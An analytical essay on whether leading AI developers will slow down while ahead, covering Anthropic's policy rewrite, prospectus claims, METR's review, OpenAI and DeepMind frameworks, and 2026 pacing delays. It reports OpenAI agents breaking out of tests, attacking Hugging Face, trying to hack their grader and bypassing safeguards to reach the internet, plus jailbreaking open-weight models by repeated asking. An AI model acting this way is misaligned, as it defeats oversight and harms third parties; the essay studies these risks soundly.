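Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces changes to the relevant paragraph in the prospectus for the company's share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it. It based the 10 November claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

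The same threshold defines a highly capable model, so the lead clause may now apply. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether it does. According to Zinner, the company said it was evaluating the implications and that more reports would follow. To decide, Anthropic would have to settle whether meeting the threshold by expectation means that it "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and whether it has clear evidence about its rivals.

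METR, an outside evaluator, had already come close to a different verdict on Anthropic's earlier models. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that the figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that they had not. When a result is this close, whether Anthropic has a duty depends on the method, which Anthropic chooses. Still, METR could examine private figures and publish its disagreement, which is more scrutiny than Williams and Freund expected in the spring,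 when they worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

The prospectus also shows what Anthropic would risk by delaying at this threshold. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve its own AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also takes Anthropic to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it would pace itself only if the whole industry did. Its November delay shows that it will do a little more than that. But the lead clause would have Anthropic slow down at the point where the plan it presented to investors starts to succeed.

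### Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite

Karnofsky defends the new policy as better for safety than the old one, not as a reluctant concession. He thinks rigid commitments are harder to get right than he used to believe. A rigid promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't. Staff may then spend scarce time complying with a rule that no longer makes sense, and the annoyance can turn colleagues against safety work in general.

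Karnofsky gives Anthropic's security programme as a partial example. To meet its ASL-3 standard, the company worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes stealing a model harder. He thinks that was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small improvements that would have made the company more secure overall.

His more serious charge is that the pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Under the old policy, the company would face enormously expensive protections or a pause if it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, so its staff had a reason to conclude that the model had not. Any rule that penalises people for reporting bad news has this weakness, but it would be particularly dangerous here because governments and the public depend on the company's own reports.

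Karnofsky also argues that there is a long "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of helping novices make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects most people would see a company that stopped on its own in such a period as raising a false alarm. He accepts that a unilateral pause might someday be the best way to warn of danger, but does not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

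His strongest evidence is for the value of written goals that stop short of a pause. He believes that without something very much like the policy, Anthropic would never have made its models as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never one of the policy's core aims.

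The events of November are consistent with his argument about distortion but do not prove it. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic declared a threshold met based on its forecasts. A company facing an automatic pause would have been tempted not to do so. But Anthropic made the declaration in a securities filing, where companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Fear of those penalties may explain the candour just as well. The new policy also leaves some of the temptation in place, since a company in the lead that calls its own model highly capable may still have to delay.

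### The people who relied on the pledge

Critics answer that a company cannot freely revise a promise once other people have acted on it. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. They said this when he accused Anthropic of breaking a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and told him to hold the company to this policy instead. Another commenter wrote that the change broke a meaningful promise on which many people had based career decisions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on.

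Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always had the right to revise the policy, and that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans because of those promises. He added that his own earlier writing had recommended escape clauses. The commenter who had spoken to many employees accepted that Karnofsky himself had been clear, but said the staff had never mentioned such a condition. The 2023 post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* announced that the company had "formally committed" to the policy. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

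Anthropic therefore acted within its written rights but abandoned an expectation it had encouraged. This is close to what Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts. Anthropic gained recruits and goodwill from the pledge early, then dropped it when its leaders thought they might well cross the thresholds at which it would become burdensome within two years. But Anthropic never reached the point at which the old policy would have required it to stop, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the pledge under pressure. Several critics also concluded that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at any time, an objection that applies equally to the lead clause.

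Williams and Freund had mixed views of the change. They reacted badly at first because they thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies deployment would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

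On reflection, they became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the escape clause had always made the pledge conditional. As they saw it, the company could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and invoked the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred a third option, dropping the pledge openly and publishing more about the risks.

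Their argument shows that an honest statement is better than a promise the company would not keep, but not that Anthropic could promise nothing more. Williams and Freund suggest that it commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals and require board approval for any model above a certain capability. Outsiders could check promises like these, and Anthropic could keep them without giving up its lead. They also argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, as Amodei has since begun to do.

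### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards before releasing any model with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons or hacking. At the more dangerous "Critical" level, it would also need safeguards during development, and would halt development until it had worked out what they should be. This halt does not depend on who is ahead, so it resembles Anthropic's 2023 pledge more than lead-then-slow.

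OpenAI also gave itself an escape clause that let it lower its requirements if another developer built or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival. Outsiders can see a rival's release, and the public acknowledgement resembles the admission METR recommended in 2023. But OpenAI's leaders decide whether the conditions hold, on the advice of an internal safety group, and the company has no extra duty to slow down when it is ahead.

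The stop-and-assist promise in OpenAI's Charter, which the company has reportedly given up, also depended on OpenAI's own judgement. OpenAI would have decided whether the other project was careful and close enough to AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Its founders had not trusted Google to build AGI first, so OpenAI was unlikely to decide that Google, the rival they had most in mind, met both conditions.

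Google DeepMind made its promises depend on other companies before Anthropic's rewrite. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous before the safeguards were in place. By 2025 the company said only that its response might include a hold. It had also added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. It did not specify how similar the protections had to be, how many developers had to adopt them or who would decide, so an outsider could not tell when the company had released itself from its promises. Like OpenAI, it made no promise about what it would do with a lead.

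## Calls to slow down in 2026 and the first voluntary delays

While developers said the dangerous period was still to come, nobody could tell whether a leader would slow down during it. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the present was the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and that developers had to slow down enough to get through it safely. By then OpenAI had twice stopped training its newest models, and Anthropic had delayed training its next one.

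### A request for the means to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need a way to gain time, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. "Pacing" has since become the usual word for deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI progress without halting it.

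The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. They named no date or level of capability at which anyone should use the tools, and they promised nothing on behalf of their employers. Yet some of them help run companies that could slow down on their own. They include Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

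Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If he is right, a careful leader would not slow down on its own, so the plan's fourth premise is false. Sutskever thought pacing would work only if countries did it together, and warned that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

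### Amodei's three steps

Altman talked to his staff about slowing down before Amodei published anything on it. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a report that Altman had told an all-hands meeting about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Former researchers had issued widely shared warnings, some employees had resigned, and OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had worked together to break out of test environments.

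Amodei's essay followed on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents hit targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

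He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee. The evaluators check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to judge the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
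3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The only step Anthropic committed to on its own was accepting embedded evaluators. This step doesn't slow development, but it reduces a company's secrecy and makes its later promises easier to check, which is why Amodei called it the key to verifying any commitment on pace. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

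Altman replied the same day, agreeing that the companies needed to pace the frontier and promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Reece (2026) reproduced the reply in *Pacing the frontier*. Altman's specific promise fits Amodei's claim that good practices spread when one company adopts them in public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) added that Altman expected the shift towards safety to have downsides, but thought them worth accepting to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that both chief executives wanted a slowdown, although neither had yet said how much slower his own company would go.

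The other two steps need governments. Competitors who agree to slow their output may break competition law, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei wanted the US government to exempt such agreements from antitrust law.

Amodei's three steps therefore differ from lead-then-slow. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If every company slows down equally, no company gives up its lead. The racing models in an earlier section suggest that this would work much better than restraint by one company, but it also means that the leader would give up very little under the September essay's proposal.

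### What OpenAI and Anthropic delayed

OpenAI was the first to pause training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated its first halt to July, after the attack on Hugging Face became public, and Kahn (2026) reported that it lasted two weeks. In August, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also moved resources into safety.

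OpenAI paused again in late September. According to Condon, it did so hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Lotz gives a more serious cause, that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to its own failures. It expected to have to pause again, and it promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left OpenAI to decide whether it had met its own condition.

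Anthropic announced two measures on 30 November, including a delay to its next model. It had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The delay would give it time to improve both, especially the protection of its model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. No actual or suspected incident had prompted it. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress by January was not good enough.

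As its other measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

This wording leaves Anthropic considerable room:

- The wait covers only capability research, so Anthropic can put the new model to work on safety research at once. This is an advantage, because for two weeks its best model can help with safety but not with capabilities.
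- Older models can carry on with capability research during the wait.
- A model that does not advance the frontier needs no wait. Read literally, the rule would not apply to a new Anthropic model that only matched a rival's best. The company would be free to go faster when it was behind, as lead-then-slow implies.

Amodei wanted a stricter version written into law. A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. The proposals would also let the government block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

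On the same day, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew. He also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and he invited every other frontier company to promise the same. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked the idea that the head of one of the largest AI companies could only worry about how fast AI was progressing.

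OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI can become, while Anthropic's waiting period limits how quickly it develops. A company can accept a distant limit without slowing down until it gets close. Altman's promise therefore has the same weakness as earlier promises to slow down later, because it concerns a decision OpenAI has not yet had to make. OpenAI's pauses in July and September, by contrast, delayed its work immediately.

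### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, estimated the effect of each measure on two milestones. One is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research and development. The other is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Assumption | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
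|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | The wait lasts throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **Legal wait of 60 to 90 days** | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The group estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thought this estimate slightly too low. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, so the true delays could be quite different. Lifland called the assumption behind the legal wait generous, since Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, and developers could release many small improvements without triggering the wait.

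A 14-day wait for each new model delays research by much less than 14 days per model, because the previous model continues to do research in the meantime. Suppose, in a simple example that is not the AI Futures Project's model, that each model makes research 20 percent faster than the one before. The old model then needs 14 days for work that the new one could do in 11.7, so the next generation arrives 2.3 days later than it otherwise would. After six generations, the delays add up to 14 days. If each model instead doubled the speed of research, the delay would be seven days per generation.

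The wait therefore slows progress most when AI contributes most to it, which is the situation Amodei fears. It also limits how many generations of models, each helping to build the next, can follow one another in a year, to at most 26 with a 14-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait. Neither limit would have an effect while a new generation takes months to train, but both would if AI shortened that to a few days.

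The pretraining delay has a smaller effect because Anthropic can still use the six weeks to improve its existing models and test ideas for later ones. Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a model that reaches customers six weeks late could cost Anthropic sales and prestige even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later. The delay would then be good evidence that Anthropic is willing to give something up, but would do little to make the world safer.

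### Has a leader begun to spend its lead?

The November measures are the closest a leading developer has come to carrying out the lead-then-slow plan. Anthropic slowed part of its capability work while at or near the front, without assurance that its rivals would do the same. No incident had forced it to do so, and it had already dropped its written pledge to pause. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If so, that could matter more than the six weeks, because it would slow research itself.

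If Anthropic is three months ahead, a two-week delay uses up about 15 percent of its lead, and a four-week delay about 31 percent. Amodei once suggested spending a quarter of a two-year lead on safety, so the 14-day wait could be a similar share of a much shorter lead. But these figures assume that Anthropic continues its experiment throughout the takeoff. If it abandons the wait after two or three models, it will have used up a few days of its lead.

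Anthropic's delay would also have to make up for the racing that got it ahead. If Anthropic gained its lead purely by its own speed, the world lost three months, or about 13 weeks. If late safety work were three times as valuable as work done now, four weeks at the end would be worth twelve weeks now, slightly less than the time lost. The comparison looks better for Anthropic if its rivals would have advanced just as fast without it, but then its lead would be smaller too.

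OpenAI's pauses make the comparison harder still, because OpenAI is the obvious alternative leader and has halted training twice. The difference may be that Anthropic slowed down before an incident and OpenAI after one. That could matter a great deal if nobody can recover from the first serious incident, but it is a smaller difference than the one between a company that slows down and one that never does.

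The same commenter estimated that OpenAI's safety problems in the autumn had held it up by about as much as Anthropic's delay. If that is right, Anthropic may have lost unusually little ground by slowing down when it did. OpenAI's pauses may also have hurt it less than they seem to. Siddiqui reported in September that demand for OpenAI's newest model had strained its computing power so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Any chips that a pause freed from training could have served paying customers.

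Some readers doubted that Anthropic had delayed anything. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would expose such an egregious public deception. Both points are reasonable, but a whistleblower would need to know that the original date was November. The embedded evaluators are better placed to settle this because they could compare the schedule with what the company did.

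#### Whether the steps are large enough

By Amodei's own standard, the measures are much too small. In September he wrote of gaining an extra year or two. Anthropic's wait adds about four weeks before AI can do nearly all white-collar work, and even the legal wait he proposed adds five months at most. He also expected that a swarm able to take over the internet could exist between March and September 2027, and delaying dangerous capabilities by two or three days barely changes that timing.

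Mowshowitz gives a reason why Amodei might still be satisfied. He reads Amodei as believing that good engineering and management, with moderate caution, can reduce AI's risks to an acceptable level. On that view, a company mostly needs enough time to do its work properly, and six weeks may be enough to secure model weights. Lifland instead believes developers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with help from AI. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, so he considers a few weeks useful mainly as a start.

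Lifland still called the 14-day wait non-negligible, and saw value in practising the technique. A company that has never held back a new model does not know which teams will ask for exceptions, or how to stop staff from using it by mistake. It would be better to learn this during a 14-day wait than a 90-day one. Lifland would prefer a longer wait, combined with limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. He was less keen on blocking models until their developers show they are safe, and expected any such decision to involve contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them.

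#### Whether asking for rules excuses racing

Critics of the plan can also read the calls for collective action as a new way to license racing. A company that says "we would slow down if everyone did" can continue at full speed while it waits for a law. This objection applies to the July statement, whose signatories asked a government to build tools but did not commit their own companies to anything. It also applies in part to OpenAI's November essay.

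Dave Karpf objected to Amodei's September essay because the company asking for a slowdown was the one winning. A common speed limit would tend to preserve the ranking at the time it began, and Amodei had promised that developers would not lose their commercial advantage through pacing. Rivals would lose the chance to overtake Anthropic by spending more, while Anthropic would keep its customers. But if a company in third place asked for the same rule, people would suspect it of wanting time to catch up. Every developer gains or loses from a slowdown, so a developer's interest in the rule cannot show whether the rule is good.

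A better test of the excuse is how much a company does without waiting for the rule. Antitrust law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together, but it does not prevent any of them from waiting 60 days alone, and Anthropic chose to wait 14. Reuters took the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had sold shares worth $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and that its stock had begun trading eleven days before the announcement.

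The gap also gives a rough measure of how much of the slowdown depends on other companies. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of what its chief executive thinks the law should require. A company that only wanted an excuse to race would not have needed to wait at all, but the wait is too short to show that a leader will slow down as far as it believes necessary. Anthropic may narrow the gap by lengthening the wait before any law requires it to. If competitors adopt the same wait and Anthropic still keeps to 14 days, it will be harder to blame the competition.

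An earlier test will come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. The paragraph announcing the delay gives no measure of what would be good enough. If the company extends the delay while rivals keep training, it will have given up more of its lead for safety than it promised. If it starts on time, outsiders will need the evaluators' account to tell whether it met the higher standard or started because it didn't want to wait longer.

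## The reply that restraint hands the frontier to less careful developers

Developers who want the law to slow everyone down, but slow themselves much less in the meantime, justify this by pointing to their competitors. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the best case for this position. Anthropic argues that society faces the combined risk from all AI developers. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic writes that this situation has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

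Someone who doesn't care about Anthropic's profits can accept this argument, because it grants that a pause would make the developer's own models safer and objects only to the effect on everyone else. By July 2026 many people at rival companies agreed with it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to the game in which two people each do better by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing.

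The argument has four premises:

1. If a careful developer holds back, others will do the same work at nearly the same time (replacement).
2. Those others are less careful.
3. A developer at the frontier makes other developers safer, and it would lose this influence by falling behind.
4. Losing the influence would do more harm than the time gained would do good.

The reply works only if all four conditions hold. If followers could not keep going without the leader, its pause would slow the whole field. If they were just as careful as the leader, the pause would mostly change who earns the money. A developer without influence could drop back without harming anyone else, and even one with influence might do more good by dropping back and giving the world several extra months.

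### How much followers depend on the leader

If a leading developer stops and its followers keep their speed, it delays the frontier by the length of its lead. If the followers have been relying on the leader's work, they will slow down too, and the delay will be longer.

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examined how companies with little computing power keep up with the leaders. Most of these companies are Chinese, and many release open-weight models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Ho considered three ways to make up for such a gap. A follower can invent better methods than the leaders, copy their methods, or train its own models on the output of theirs.

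He doubts that followers invent faster. Testing new methods takes a lot of computing power, and the richest companies can also pay for the best researchers. Copying is easier, because even just knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to put its effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers had their own such models within months, some using several times less computing power.

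Ho still does not think copying can close a tenfold gap. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially those that publish their models.

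Training on a stronger model's output, usually called distillation, helps followers most. Ho compared versions of the Chinese model Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. R1 scored 97.3 percent on a mathematics test and 71.5 percent on hard science questions. The largest Qwen version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3 and 62.1 percent. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 83.9 and 33.8 percent, so a small model can pick up much of a narrow skill but much less general knowledge. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut a company's computing costs by a factor of several, but not ten.

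Followers use distillation on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models to train Chinese ones. In October 2024, Anthropic had dropped a promise to protect models at its then-current safety level against distillation, because those models had not reached dangerous capabilities. That reason covers what a copied model could do, but not how much copying would speed up a rival.

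### How far behind the followers are

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking skills. The post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private so that developers had no public copy of the questions to train on.

| Comparison | Source | Lag in months |
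|---|---|---|
| **Open and closed models, general index, since January 2026** | Epoch AI | 4 on average |
| **Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026** | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
| **Open and closed models, hacking, two 2026 models** | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| **Open and closed models, hacking, most of 2025** | AISI | 6 to 10 |
| **Open and closed models, public benchmarks** | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 |
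| **Open and closed models, private benchmarks** | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 |
| **Chinese and American models, general index, since 2023** | Epoch AI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

The lag on private benchmarks is nearly twice as long as on public ones, probably because some developers tune their models to well-known tests. The true lag in general ability may therefore be longer than the four months on Epoch AI's index. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI saw the lag in hacking shrink, while Epoch AI's average for general capability was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

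Events in November 2026 suggest that the followers' speed depends partly on the leaders. A new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the measures were delaying flagship models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the measures as a clampdown on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. Because the measures came at the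 same time, nobody can yet tell how much of the delay comes from reduced access to chips and how much from lost access to American models.

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, and a third of its speed comes from the leader's methods and outputs. If the leader stops and cuts off access, the follower needs nine months instead of six to reach the frontier, and then advances it at two-thirds of its old speed. The follower would replace the leader slowly and only in part. But if a third company with as much computing power as the leader is one month behind, the frontier stands still for only one month, however much the weaker follower depends on the leader.

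In 2026, several companies are at the frontier. Amodei has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not need to distil each other's models to keep up. The claim that others would replace a company that stops is therefore close to true if only one stops, but it would be false for at least several months if those three stopped together.

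### Whether the others are less careful

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade seven AI developers on safety. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. xAI and Meta each received a D, while Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each received an F. No company scored better than a D on its plans for keeping superhuman AI under control. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which counts against Chinese developers that follow government rules instead of writing their own policies. Still, the ranking supports the claim that some of the companies that would take a careful developer's place are less careful.

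Direct tests of open-weight models support this reply more strongly. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times. Developers of open-weight models also cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The models are cheap to misuse too. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

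It is less clear how safe the careful companies are. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* estimated that anyone can trick any developer's model into giving forbidden help with about ten hours of effort, though he had spent only about five hours on the question. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models have become much harder to trick in the areas the company protects most. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, which had the second-best grade, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from a developer with an F, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' risk management, called this overstated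 because attackers change tactics faster than institutions such as hospitals can respond.

It is therefore hard to find a rival that satisfies both of the first two premises. The companies that could replace Anthropic within weeks are mainly OpenAI and Google, whose grades were close to its own. The clearly less careful developers are mostly months behind and partly dependent on the leaders. xAI and Meta are possible exceptions, since both have large budgets and poor grades. Neither has been an immediate replacement so far, and Ho suggests that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 performed poorly for the computing power that went into them. However, a company with that much hardware could still improve quickly.

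### What a place at the frontier buys

The spread of written safety policies is the best evidence that a developer can make its rivals safer. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and they trace parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act to these policies. Lawmakers had a working model to copy, which an organization outside the industry could not easily have given them. In a second case, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators on the day Amodei announced the same promise.

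Karnofsky thinks this happens through a few companies where committed employees use a policy to do something good, though the policy on paper changes little by itself. Other companies then try to match whatever outsiders can see. He thinks laws follow because officials care a great deal about whether a rule is practical, and a company already following the rule has shown that it is. He adds that a company that ignored its business needs would be uncompetitive and would develop practices its competitors couldn't use.

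The company had to be a serious competitor for this to work, but it apparently didn't have to be in front. In September 2023 Anthropic was in second or third place, and GPT-4 was ahead of anything it had released. The idea behind the policy, the most widely copied safety practice in the industry, also came partly from METR, an evaluator that doesn't build frontier models.

The practices that have spread are mostly ones that slow developers only a little. Under a clause Anthropic calls "general upleveling", if it has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund want other companies to copy the clause, which works as well for a developer behind its rivals as for one ahead of them.

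Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made their promises to stop depend more on what their rivals did. That does not prove that any company copied another, but competition weakened these promises, the most demanding part of the policies, while Anthropic's example was spreading the rest.

A developer that falls behind may also lose the revenue that pays for the computing power and staff safety research needs. But a company can do useful safety research without the very best model. The "gold mine" that Amodei sees in current models will still have value when better ones appear. Open-weight models are only months behind the best ones, and researchers outside the companies can also study them from the inside, which AISI counts among their benefits.

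### How much influence a little restraint costs

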